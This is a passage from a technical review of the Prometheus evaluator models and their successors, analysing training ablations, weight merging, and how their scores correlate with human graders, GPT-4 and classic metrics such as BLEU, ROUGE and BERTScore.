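Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model without parts of the training data. They tested each version on new responses that GPT-4 had written to match intended scores, and on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts for which they wrote rubrics by hand. Four chatbots had answered the Vicuna prompts, and GPT-4 graded those answers in the ordinary way to provide comparison scores.

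| Version of Prometheus 7B | Intended scores, rubrics from training | Intended scores, new rubrics | GPT-4's grades on Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |

(All figures are Pearson correlations. Removing the reference answer did even more damage than either of these changes.)

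Leaving out the rubric hardly lowers the correlation when the test uses rubrics from training. GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit its rubric, so the model can probably infer much of the rubric from the instruction alone. The correlation falls by about 0.10 on new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench, where the model has less chance of guessing the criterion. The variety of the training rubrics also matters. Kim and colleagues trained another copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on a different dataset with only 12 broad rubrics. On new rubrics, its scores had a correlation of 0.454 with the intended scores, compared with 0.450 before this training.

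The results for written feedback are harder to explain. Training the model to give only a number lowered its results by at least 0.17 on GPT-4's own responses but by just 0.04 on Vicuna Bench, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 320 responses. This is possibly because GPT-4 wrote each of its responses together with the feedback, so learning to reproduce the feedback helps a model predict the intended score. That advantage would shrink on text from other chatbots. If so, written feedback is useful more for what users can learn from reading it than for improving scores.

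### Prometheus 2 and the merging of weights

The first Prometheus could only score one response at a time. To make it choose between two, Kim and colleagues had it score both repeatedly until the scores differed. For Prometheus 2, they built a second dataset, the Preference Collection, from the first model's training data. Each instruction had five responses, which make ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs. In each pair, the response with the higher intended score counted as the better one.

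GPT-4 wrote new feedback for each pair. Its prompt identified the winning response and included instructions to explain why it had won, stating the verdict only at the end. The feedback therefore reads as if the reasoning led to the verdict, although the verdict was supplied in advance. Five annotators checked a sample of 200 and found that 99.5% of the feedback agreed with its verdict, but this is little evidence that the verdicts are right.

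The obvious next step would be to train one model on both datasets. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and combined their weights. In the simplest version, each weight of the final model is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{final} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here $\theta_d$ are the weights of the copy trained on direct assessment, $\theta_p$ are those of the copy trained on pairwise ranking, and $\alpha$ sets how much each copy contributes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that is 0.30 in one copy and 0.10 in the other becomes 0.20. The merged model is no larger or slower than either copy.

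They also tried more elaborate methods and preferred one called DARE-Linear. It randomly drops some of the changes that training made to the base model and scales up the rest to compensate, before combining the two sets. The paper is inconsistent about which method was used for the smaller model. Its list of settings gives plain averaging, while its discussion of merging methods gives DARE-Linear, whose results match the headline figures. The discrepancy matters little, since average correlations for the two methods were 0.652 and 0.660.

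The base models were Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, both open models from Mistral AI. The comparison of training methods checked the models' direct assessment scores against GPT-4's on three benchmarks and their pairwise rankings against human choices on three others.

| Training | 7B, direct (correlation) | 7B, pairwise (accuracy) | 8x7B, direct (correlation) | 8x7B, pairwise (accuracy) |
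|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Direct assessment only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairwise ranking only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Separately, then merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training on both datasets together made the models worse at direct assessment than training on that format alone. Merging made the 7B model clearly better, with an average correlation of 0.624 against 0.485 for joint training. The 0.624 is probably a little too high, because it includes a correlation of 0.659 on the FLASK benchmark, where the paper's main results give 0.617. Using 0.617 lowers the average to 0.610, which is still well above joint training. In pairwise ranking, merging improved the 7B model by less than half a percentage point.

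Averaging several models often helps because their errors partly cancel. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by merging two 7B models trained on direct assessment with different random seeds. The merged model reached 0.517, slightly below a single model's 0.539, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two formats. They suggest that the tasks are similar enough to merge but too different to learn well together, and acknowledge that they can't fully explain why merging works.

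Prometheus 2 works only in its two formats. Kim and colleagues warn that it cannot score out of ten, rank five responses at once or work through a checklist. Users with another kind of rubric have to rewrite it, as *BoRP* did when it converted its rubric to five levels.

### M-Prometheus

Both earlier versions were trained only on English data. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to other languages with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It kept the English data from GPT-4 and added material in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, along with 80,000 graded translations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the additions because its non-English text was more fluent, but the new material in the five languages still uses GPT-4's 1,000 rubrics. Half of the new direct-assessment data has no reference answer, so that the models also learn to grade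 without one.

Pombal and colleagues compared each model with the version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 they had built it from. They prompted the original Qwen2.5 models to act as judges, without further training.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | M-Prometheus 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eval, up to 18 languages (accuracy) | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.682 | 0.773 |
| M-RewardBench, 23 languages (accuracy) | 0.780 | 0.775 | 0.808 | 0.795 |
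| RewardBench, English (accuracy) | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.824 | 0.797 |
| Literary translation (Kendall) | 0.177 | 0.435 | 0.311 | 0.479 |

The training helped greatly with literary translation but slightly lowered accuracy on both versions of RewardBench, a general test of whether a model can pick the better response. So a specially trained evaluator isn't always better than the general model it was trained from.

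The base model can matter more than the training. Pombal and colleagues trained several base models on the Prometheus 2 data, using joint training for simplicity. Replacing Mistral-7B, the base of Prometheus 2, with Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on M-RewardBench from 0.645 to 0.782. Some of the older Prometheus models' weakness may therefore come from their base models. Pombal and colleagues also found that training data written directly in each language generally worked better than translations of the English set.

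### Evaluators that reason before they score

Prometheus was trained on explanations that GPT-4 wrote for scores it had already been given. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead had a model reason its way to a score. They took 20,000 examples with known scores from existing datasets, including the Feedback Collection, and gave them without the scores to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They kept its reasoning only when it reached the known score, which left about 14,000 examples. They then removed those that a small model solved five times out of five, leaving about 4,000 hard ones. A drawback of the first filter is that it can also discard examples where DeepSeek-R1 was right and the known score was wrong. R3 also added yes-or-no grading to the two Prometheus formats. *mR3* (2025) extended the approach to many languages.

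Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained an evaluator without a teacher's explanations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They built 22,000 pairs of a better and a worse response. In most pairs, the worse response was a model's answer to a distorted version of the user's request. The evaluator wrote its own reasoning and earned a reward only if it chose the better response in both orders of presentation, which discouraged it from favouring whichever came first.

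The 70-billion-parameter J1 model chose correctly in 69.6% of pairs on PPE, a large benchmark. The Llama model it was built from scored 65.8% before that training. EvalPlanner, an earlier evaluator trained on the same training pairs as J1 but with a different method, scored 67.9%. During training, J1 began to list its own criteria and write its own reference answers, both of which a Prometheus user supplies.

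Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one response from 0 to 10. They used no correct scores in training and based the reward only on whether the model gave the better response in a pair the higher number. Pairs are much easier to collect than scores, but this reward doesn't define what a 7 means, whereas a Prometheus score of 4 at least refers to a written description.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), from Salesforce AI Research, focused on training data instead. Its FARE models learned from 2.5 million examples of five grading tasks, including checking single steps of an argument. The training method was simply to generate judgments, reject the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest. The 20-billion-parameter FARE model outperformed specialised evaluators with more than 70 billion parameters.

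### Changes in 2026

Work in 2026 has moved from the five-level rubric to lists of separate criteria. The evaluator in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) first picks the most important requirement it can check objectively, such as a word limit. It then checks both responses against each criterion in turn before picking a winner.

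In many current systems, the grader also writes the rubric. This saves work, but the grader may leave out something the user cares about. *RubricBench* (2026) measures the share of human-written criteria that the generated rubric covers, and compares judgments made with generated and human-written rubrics.

Some evaluator models give scores without written feedback. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks a small model whether a response meets one criterion and reads the score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The score therefore doesn't depend on randomly sampled words, but the user gets no explanation. Much of the appeal is speed. In *BoRP*, M-Prometheus 14B graded 6,200 conversations an hour on one graphics processor, while a smaller model that predicts the score without writing feedback graded 57,800. Cheaper graders may still make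 the same mistakes, though. The subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes its decision models as cheaper, faster and "wrong in the same places".

### Prometheus-Eval is not always Prometheus

Prometheus-Eval is a software framework for running evaluations, and it can use judges other than the Prometheus models. In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) present a "Prometheus Evaluation" of their Hindi and English language model. They describe the Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus judges but state that they used GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their scores therefore come from a prompted judge and don't show whether Prometheus is reliable. The choice of judge can make a large difference. On Vicuna Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.335 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.666 for the 7B version of Prometheus 2.

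## How closely the scores match human graders

The two main Prometheus papers report very different correlations with human scores for the same 13-billion-parameter model. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.897, slightly above the 0.882 of GPT-4 as a prompted judge. *Prometheus 2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.449 for the same model on another benchmark, level with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Since the model had not changed, the difference must come from the tests.

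### Two tests of one model

For the 2023 test, Kim and colleagues chose 45 items at random from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, a chat benchmark the same size as Vicuna Bench. GPT-4 had written the prompts and responses in Feedback Bench using the same procedure that produced the training data. Every item had its own detailed rubric, and the researchers left out mathematics and coding. Nine paid annotators scored the responses.

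The human scores in the 2024 test came from *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Ten people with degrees in subjects from chemistry to business graded four chatbots' responses to 200 prompts, including some on mathematics or code. *FLASK* has only 12 rubrics, each for a broad skill such as factuality or readability, and the graders scored each response on the three skills most relevant to its prompt.

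| | 2023 test | 2024 test (FLASK) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 45 items | 200 prompts, about 2,000 scores |
| Rubrics | One per item | 12 broad skills |
| Mathematics and code | Left out | Included |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.897 | 0.449 |
| GPT-4 | 0.882 | 0.679 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.392 | 0.450 |

The text of the *Prometheus 2* paper mentions 2,000 FLASK responses, but four chatbots and 200 prompts give only 800. The paper's benchmark table lists 2,000 judgments, which is more plausible.

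### Sampling error

A correlation based on 45 items is imprecise. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.897$ and $n = 45$, $z$ is 1.457, with a standard error of 0.154. The 95% interval for $z$ is therefore 1.457 ± 0.302, which converts back to a correlation between 0.82 and 0.94. The interval for GPT-4's correlation of 0.882 is 0.79 to 0.93, so the test gives no real evidence that Prometheus is the better grader.

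The FLASK figure is more precise, but less so than if its 2,000 scores were independent, because many of them share a prompt. Even if we cautiously assume only 200 independent observations, the interval for 0.449 is 0.33 to 0.55. That is far below 0.82, so sampling error alone cannot explain the gap.

### The spread of quality

A correlation also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose an evaluator model grades two sets of five letters and makes the same errors, in points, in both: +1, −1, 0, +1 and −1.

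| | People | Evaluator model | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good and very bad letters | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.80 |
| Letters of similar quality | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 0.48 |

The evaluator is equally accurate on both sets, but its errors are larger relative to the differences between the letters in the second. If errors are unrelated to quality, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, then

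$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The spread of scores probably differed between the two tests. GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Bench responses to cover every score from 1 to 5, but Kim and colleagues found the scores extremely skewed towards 5 in the part of FLASK they used to train a comparison model. Ye and colleagues noticed that their human graders tended to choose middle scores, which narrows the spread further.

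A difference in spread is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. The fall in correlation from 0.897 to 0.449 means that $\sigma_q/\sigma_e$ drops from 2.03 to 0.50. If Prometheus made errors of the same size in both tests, the spread of quality on FLASK would have to be a quarter of that in the 2023 test. Scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1.41, and a quarter of that is 0.35. With a standard deviation that small, about six responses in seven could have the same score and the rest differ by one point. This is hard to believe, because people saw clear differences between the chatbots on FLASK.

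### Disagreement among people

Noise in the human scores lowers correlations too. Ye and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.488 among their graders, well below the customary minimum of 0.667. If alpha approximates the reliability of one person's scores, a grader with perfect judgment would correlate with them at $\sqrt{0.488} = 0.70$. Dividing Prometheus's correlation of 0.449 by 0.70 gives 0.64 as a rough estimate of its correlation with noise-free human scores.

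This correction may be too generous. In Ye and colleagues' test, an earlier version of GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.732, slightly above the ceiling. That can happen if the human scores are averages over several people, which are less noisy than one person's scores. Either way, much of the gap remains after accounting for noise in the human scores.

People must have agreed much better on the 45 items, because by the same reasoning a correlation of 0.897 is possible only if the human scores have a reliability of at least $0.897^2$, or 0.80. Wide differences in quality would also help people agree, since it is easier to agree on an excellent response and a terrible one than on two decent ones.

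Agreement between human graders varies widely across studies. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators gave the same label to only about a quarter of the items, and a prompted judge agreed with people more often where people agreed with each other. But a judge can correlate poorly with human scores even when the human graders agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people graded 300 responses from a very small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, yet the scores of two prompted judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters had correlations of only 0.340 and 0.275 with the human average. The 8-billion-parameter judge also scored responses 23 points too high on average, an error that correlation does not measure.

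### Test data that resembles the training data

A narrower spread and noisier human scores should affect every grader, so GPT-4 can serve as a rough control. Its correlation fell from 0.882 to 0.679, which corresponds to halving $\sigma_q/\sigma_e$. The same halving would lower Prometheus's correlation from 0.897 to about 0.71, but it fell to 0.449. Something that affects Prometheus more than GPT-4 must have caused the rest of the drop.

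This estimate is rough because it relies on 45 items and the papers used different versions of GPT-4. It also doesn't fit GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose correlation rose from 0.392 to 0.450 when it should have fallen. The first figure has an interval of 0.11 to 0.61, but even a starting value of 0.61 would imply a fall to about 0.36, below the observed 0.450.

The most likely cause specific to Prometheus is that some of the 45 items resembled its training data. Its agreement with GPT-4 drops similarly on unfamiliar material, in tests with far more items. The same tests included GPT-4 itself and the evaluator that Kim and colleagues trained on 12 broad rubrics from FLASK.

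| Test | Prometheus 13B | Llama-2-Chat 13B trained on FLASK | GPT-4, same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.860 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.466 | 0.307 | 0.925 |
| MT Bench | 0.473 | 0.417 | 0.952 |
| FLASK | 0.467 | 0.517 | 0.835 |

(The first row shows correlations with the intended scores, the others with GPT-4's own grades.)

GPT-4's scores on the last three benchmarks were fairly stable, so noise in them cannot account for Prometheus's low figures. Prometheus does far better than the evaluator trained on FLASK on Feedback Bench, which matches Prometheus's training data, but worse on FLASK. Kim and colleagues suggest that the style of the prompts matters. Prometheus's training prompts are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for new ways to handle traffic and pollution, whereas the benchmarks contain short ones, such as a request to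 explain quantum mechanics.

The 45 items also seem unrepresentative of Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. If two graders both correlate strongly with the same human scores, they must correlate with each other. For Prometheus ($P$), GPT-4 ($G$) and people ($H$), the lowest possible value is

$$r_{PG} \ge r_{PH}\,r_{GH} - \sqrt{(1-r_{PH}^2)(1-r_{GH}^2)}$$

Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 with human graders and GPT-4's of 0.882 imply that the two models' scores had a correlation of at least 0.58 with each other on the 45 items, and 0.79 if their errors are unrelated. Across all 320 responses in each benchmark, the correlations between the two models were only 0.466 and 0.473, so Prometheus probably agreed with GPT-4 more on the 45 items than on those benchmarks as a whole. This could be because the 45 items included some from Feedback Bench, or because they left out mathematics and coding, which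 Kim and colleagues name as areas where GPT-4 is hard to beat.

The 0.897 figure is therefore best read as a result for familiar material without mathematics or code, and 0.449 is the better estimate for a mixed set of prompts.

### Prometheus 2 against people

The 2024 models did better on FLASK, with correlations of 0.545 and 0.555, closing about half of the gap between the first Prometheus and GPT-4. Kim and colleagues also compared the graders with people on BiGGen Bench, which has 2,840 human judgments, and on pairs of responses from MT Bench, excluding pairs that people had called a tie.

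| Grader | FLASK (correlation) | BiGGen Bench (correlation) | MT Bench pairs (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.377 | 0.310 | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.455 | 70.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompted | 0.420 | 0.322 | 71.4% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.472 | 72.0% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.679 | 0.599 | 79.9% |

All the correlations in the table come from tests with a reference answer, and they fall without one. On the pairs, the larger Prometheus 2 agreed with people about 72% of the time and GPT-4 about 80%, while guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning barely improved Prometheus 2's agreement on pairs, since the Mixtral model it was built from already reached 71.4% with prompting alone. It helped much more with direct assessment, raising the correlation on FLASK by 0.135.

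BiGGen Bench also tests whether broad rubrics caused the low figures on FLASK. It has a separate, handwritten rubric for every prompt, and *SPRI* (2025) summarises its finding that such rubrics make evaluators more accurate than broad ones. Yet both Prometheus 2 models and GPT-4 correlated less well with people on BiGGen Bench than on FLASK. The prompts and responses differ too, so this doesn't show that specific rubrics are useless, but it does show that they don't guarantee a correlation near 0.9.

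### Human comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three people graded 200 very short stories, each with an ending rewritten to fit a changed event. They graded the stories for logic, connection between parts, completeness and narrative structure. Scores from M-Prometheus, a fine-tuned evaluator with 14 billion parameters, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the median human score. The correlation was 0.44 for Gemini-3-Flash, which was prompted to act as a judge.

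The human annotators did not agree closely with each other either. Each annotator's scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. By this measure, M-Prometheus was somewhat worse than a typical annotator and Gemini was about as good. Gemini may be slightly worse than this comparison suggests, because the models were compared with the median of all three annotators, which is less noisy than a median of two. Another evaluator model, Selene, had a correlation of −0.05 with people on whether a story was logical. Liu and colleagues report its average correlation over the four criteria as 0.25, but their figures for the individual criteria average 0.22.

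*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the features of a response that make models and people grade differently. Six judge models, including the larger Prometheus 2, evaluated about 2,800 responses from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena without reference answers. The method predicts the human score from the judge's score and then checks whether features such as length improve the prediction.

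All six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people would have given them. This is surprising, since researchers usually worry that language models favour length too much, but both can be true if people favour it even more. On Chatbot Arena, people also valued creative and engaging responses more than Prometheus 2 did, while Prometheus 2 gave more credit for bold text. Maia Polo and colleagues did not vary these features experimentally, so people may value something that tends to come with length, such as detail, rather than length itself.

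### GPT-4 as the standard

Much of the evidence for Prometheus is its agreement with GPT-4. That is the right comparison for someone who wants a cheaper replacement for GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence of good grading, because GPT-4 wrote the training data. If Prometheus learned GPT-4's mistakes along with its good judgments, both would raise the measured agreement. Even a perfect copy of GPT-4 would have a correlation of only 0.679 with human graders on FLASK.

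High agreement with GPT-4 is also weak evidence, by itself, of agreement with people. On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.659 with GPT-4, which had a correlation of 0.679 with people. Given these two figures, the inequality used above and its matching upper limit allow any correlation between Prometheus 2 and people from −0.10 to 1.00. The actual value, which can only be found using human scores, was 0.555.

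The choice of standard can even change which grader looks better. Auto-J is another open evaluator model with 13 billion parameters:

| Grader on FLASK | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.470 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.473 | 0.430 | 0.370 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.561 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.659 | 0.626 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 0.736 | – |

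The first Prometheus matches the scores of both reference models more closely than Auto-J does, but it matches human scores slightly less closely. The differences of 0.024 against human scores and 0.032 against GPT-4's are both small enough to be due to chance.

Comparing the Prometheus 2 models with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which did not write their training data, partly checks whether they merely picked up GPT-4's peculiarities. If they had, they should agree with Claude much less than with GPT-4. Across Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, their agreement with Claude was only 0.01 to 0.06 lower, so most of what they learned is not peculiar to GPT-4.

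Language models may share scoring tendencies that human graders don't. On FLASK, Claude and GPT-4 agreed more closely with each other than with human graders, partly because the human scores were noisy. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their six model judges differed from people in similar ways, and suggested that similar training was the reason.

Newer models show the same pattern. In the astronomy pilot of *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human raters and five prompted judges labelled the same material. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which can be read like Krippendorff's alpha. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from rival companies, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with one of the human raters. The older GPT-4.1 had 0.26 with that rater, and the two human raters had 0.17 with each other.

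## How evaluator scores move with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

Prometheus is usually given the same reference answer that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore use, which may partly explain any correlation between its scores and theirs. There is little reason to run a model with billions of parameters if its scores mostly match ROUGE's, and if they often differ, users need to know whether the Prometheus scores are better.

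### What Prometheus does with the reference answer

Kim and colleagues included a reference answer so that the evaluator would not have to solve the task itself. In the Canberra example, the reference gives the correct city. A model that uses the reference as an answer key would accept "Canberra is Australia's seat of government" and reject the Sydney answer, while one that only checks how similar the two texts look would score the Sydney answer higher, as ROUGE-L does.

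The training data could encourage either habit. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote two different responses meant to deserve a 5, and one of them became the reference answer. Because the same model wrote both for the same target score, the other response probably resembles the reference more than a response written to deserve a 1 does. Resemblance to the reference would then help predict the score during training, but would be less useful for judging a good letter in a very different style.

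Removing the reference shows how much Prometheus relies on it. When Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model without reference answers, its correlation with the intended scores on new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues kept the trained models as they were and withheld the reference only when grading:

| Correlation with people on FLASK | With reference | Without reference |
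|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 |

For the larger model, withholding the reference lowers the correlation by 0.144, slightly more than the 0.135 that fine-tuning added.

Part of the fall may reflect an unfamiliar prompt, since every direct-assessment example in Prometheus 2's training data had a reference. The experiments also don't show whether the evaluator uses the reference as an answer key or checks how closely the response resembles it, because either kind of evaluator would do worse without the reference. A better test would keep the response fixed and replace the reference with an equally good one in different words. An evaluator that uses the reference as an answer key should give nearly the same score, while ROUGE-L could change a lot, as it did when the Canberra example gained a second reference.

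### Why two graders agree

An evaluator model and a classic metric can agree for at least three reasons. The first is quality. A good letter requesting a boiler repair gives the date of the fault and a deadline, as the reference does, so it scores highly on both. The second is overlap in wording, which may earn high scores for a letter that repeats the reference's opening and closing phrases but never asks for a repair. The third is length, because a longer letter has more chances to match the reference and may also look more thorough to the evaluator model.

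If these three sources were unrelated to each other, and the graders' remaining errors were unrelated too, the correlation between evaluator $E$ and metric $M$ would be a simple sum:

$$r_{EM} = a_Q b_Q + a_O b_O + a_L b_L$$

Here $a_Q$, $a_O$ and $a_L$ are the evaluator's correlations with quality, overlap and length, and the $b$ terms are the metric's. A correlation of 0.30 between the evaluator and the metric could come entirely from quality, as $0.6 \times 0.5$, or mostly from overlap, as $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.6$. Length can lower the correlation if the metric rewards extra sentences and the evaluator penalises padding. In practice, quality and overlap are not fully separate, since good responses tend to resemble good references.

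Knowing how well each grader agrees with people does not settle how well they agree with each other. Suppose the evaluator has a correlation of 0.55 with human scores and the metric 0.30. By the inequality that earlier limited Prometheus's possible agreement with GPT-4, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

$$0.55 \times 0.30 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.55^2)(1-0.30^2)} = 0.165 \pm 0.797$$

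or from about −0.63 to 0.96. Two graders are certain to have a positive correlation with each other only if the squares of their correlations with people add up to more than 1, for example if both are above 0.71. Few graders in this field reach that on individual responses.

Partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after accounting for a third variable, here the human scores $H$. One way to compute it is to predict each grader's scores from the human scores with a straight line, and then correlate the prediction errors. The formula gives the same result directly:

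$$r_{EM \cdot H} = \frac{r_{EM} - r_{EH}\,r_{MH}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{EH}^2)(1-r_{MH}^2)}}$$

If the evaluator and the metric correlate at 0.50, the partial correlation is $(0.50 - 0.165)/0.797$, or about 0.42. Most of their agreement therefore reflects something the human scores do not capture, and overlap with the reference is an obvious candidate.

Noisy human scores can make that remainder look too large, because they capture only part of the true quality. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.488, the level of agreement among the FLASK graders, the two graders' estimated correlations with noise-free quality are 0.79 and 0.43, and the partial correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.29. Researchers can control for length in the same way, but this risks removing some of the quality too, since a letter may be longer because it includes the date and the deadline.

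### Prompted judges and classic metrics

Most published comparisons of evaluator scores with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore use prompted judges, so they cannot show how Prometheus behaves. However, they show how much the correlation depends on the task and on whether it is calculated across single responses or whole systems.

The highest figure comes from a benchmark designed to replace the judge, described in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (Imajo, Hirano and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 50 questions in Japanese, such as "What is renewable energy?", and asked for answers of about 100 characters. Three language models generated a large pool of answers, and after filtering out errors, the researchers selected 1,000 references per question instead of using one.

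The benchmark score is the average of three parts. Fluency adds up how common each run of 1 to 10 characters is among the reference answers. For runs of $w$ characters in a response of $L$ characters, it is

$$F_w = \left(1 - \frac{\max(L-100,\,0)}{50}\right)\sum_i p(g_i^w)$$

where $p(g_i^w)$ is the frequency of the $i$-th run in the reference set. The first factor reduces the score of responses over 100 characters and reaches zero at 150. Truthfulness is roughly the share of three-character runs that are not very rare in the reference set. Helpfulness checks for key terms chosen by hand, such as "temperature" and "resistance" in an explanation of superconductivity, so a third of the score doesn't depend on n-gram statistics.

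Across 50 language models, this score had a correlation of 0.9896 with the average rating from GPT-4o, a prompted judge. That is high for such a cheap method, and with 50 models it is unlikely to be due to chance. But several features of the test favour agreement. The answers are short and factual, and the prompt shows every model 20 examples of the required style. GPT-4o was also given a reference answer and told to compare the response with it.

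The models also varied greatly in quality, which raises the correlation. If it is a Pearson correlation, it would be about 0.57 among models that differed only a tenth as much, with the same scatter. Imajo and colleagues also compared their scores with two established Japanese benchmarks for 37 models. Those correlations were above 0.7, clearly lower than the correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of the same 50 questions. The researchers tested only short questions with a limited range of good answers and did not try tasks such as generating ideas.

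A more typical result comes from *What Comes Next?* (2026), which tests systems that continue stories. Across 32 system configurations, BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 and a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the average score of three prompted judges. BERTScore again varied little, from 8.02 to 9.08 on a 0–10 scale, while the judges' scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39.

German law exams allow a comparison at both levels. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models wrote full solutions to legal cases. GPT-5.4-mini, used as a prompted judge, graded them with an expert's reference solution in its prompt. The table includes METEOR, an older metric that, unlike BLEU, can match synonyms.

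| Metric, on 15 newly written cases | Single solutions (Pearson) | Averages of 12 models (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.83 |

BERTScore follows the judge's scores less closely than the other metrics do on single solutions, but it ranks the models better than BLEU or METEOR. On a larger set of 581 published cases, it was the best metric for ranking the models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. The order of the metrics in the last column is uncertain, though, because with only 12 models, the margins of error are very wide: the approximate 95% interval is 0.19 to 0.91 for BLEU and 0.49 to 0.95 for BERTScore.

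Nagl and colleagues attribute the strong results for word overlap to the format of German legal writing. A good solution names the rule, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and states a conclusion, citing statutes throughout. The reference solution follows the same steps in similar wording, so word overlap with it partly reflects quality.

Nagl and colleagues also checked whether the judge favoured text that resembled the reference. Experts had graded 45 of the solutions without knowing who or what wrote them, and their average grade had a correlation of about 0.72 with METEOR. The judge's grade minus the experts' grade correlated negatively with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, so the judge tended to grade solutions lower relative to the experts as overlap with the reference increased.

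This is reassuring but not conclusive. If a judge uses a narrower range of scores than people do, it will score good solutions too low and bad ones too high. If good solutions also overlap more with the reference, the judge's score minus the human score will correlate negatively with overlap, even if overlap has no effect on the judge's scores. Partial correlation avoids this problem. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.76, and combining this with the two METEOR figures gives a partial correlation of about 0.14. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of solutions, but it also supports the conclusion that most of the agreement between judge and metric reflects quality.

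In text simplification, by contrast, *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) found that the scores of several prompted judges correlated strongly with each other but poorly with existing metrics on 1,040 pairs of texts. This may be because a writer can simplify a sentence in many ways, whereas a legal exam answer has to follow a template.

*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) used judges to score answers to scientific questions, and eight similarity metrics, including BERTScore, to measure how similar four language models' answers were to each other. Two sizes of Llama, for example, gave similar answers. These comparisons involve no reference answer, so they do not show whether a judge's scores rise with a response's similarity to one.

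### Comparisons that include Prometheus

*Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024) reports system-level results from Prometheus 2 alongside BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The larger Prometheus 2 model compared pairs of responses from differently trained models and chose the response in each pair that was more faithful and relevant to a stated value.

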